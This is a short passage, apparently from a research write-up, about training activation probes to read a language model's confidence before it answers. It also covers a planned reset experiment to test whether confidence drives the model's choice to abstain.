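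The researchers have most of what they would need. In runs without an option to abstain, they trained probes to read confidence from activations just before the answer. The probes worked best at layer 37, but even there they explained only 58% of the variance in the confidence calculated from the model's probabilities and 39% in the confidence it stated in words. A full return to 28% would be strong evidence that confidence is the mechanism, as long as the random reset had no similar effect. A partial return would be harder to interpret, because the reset might have missed some of the model's confidence.
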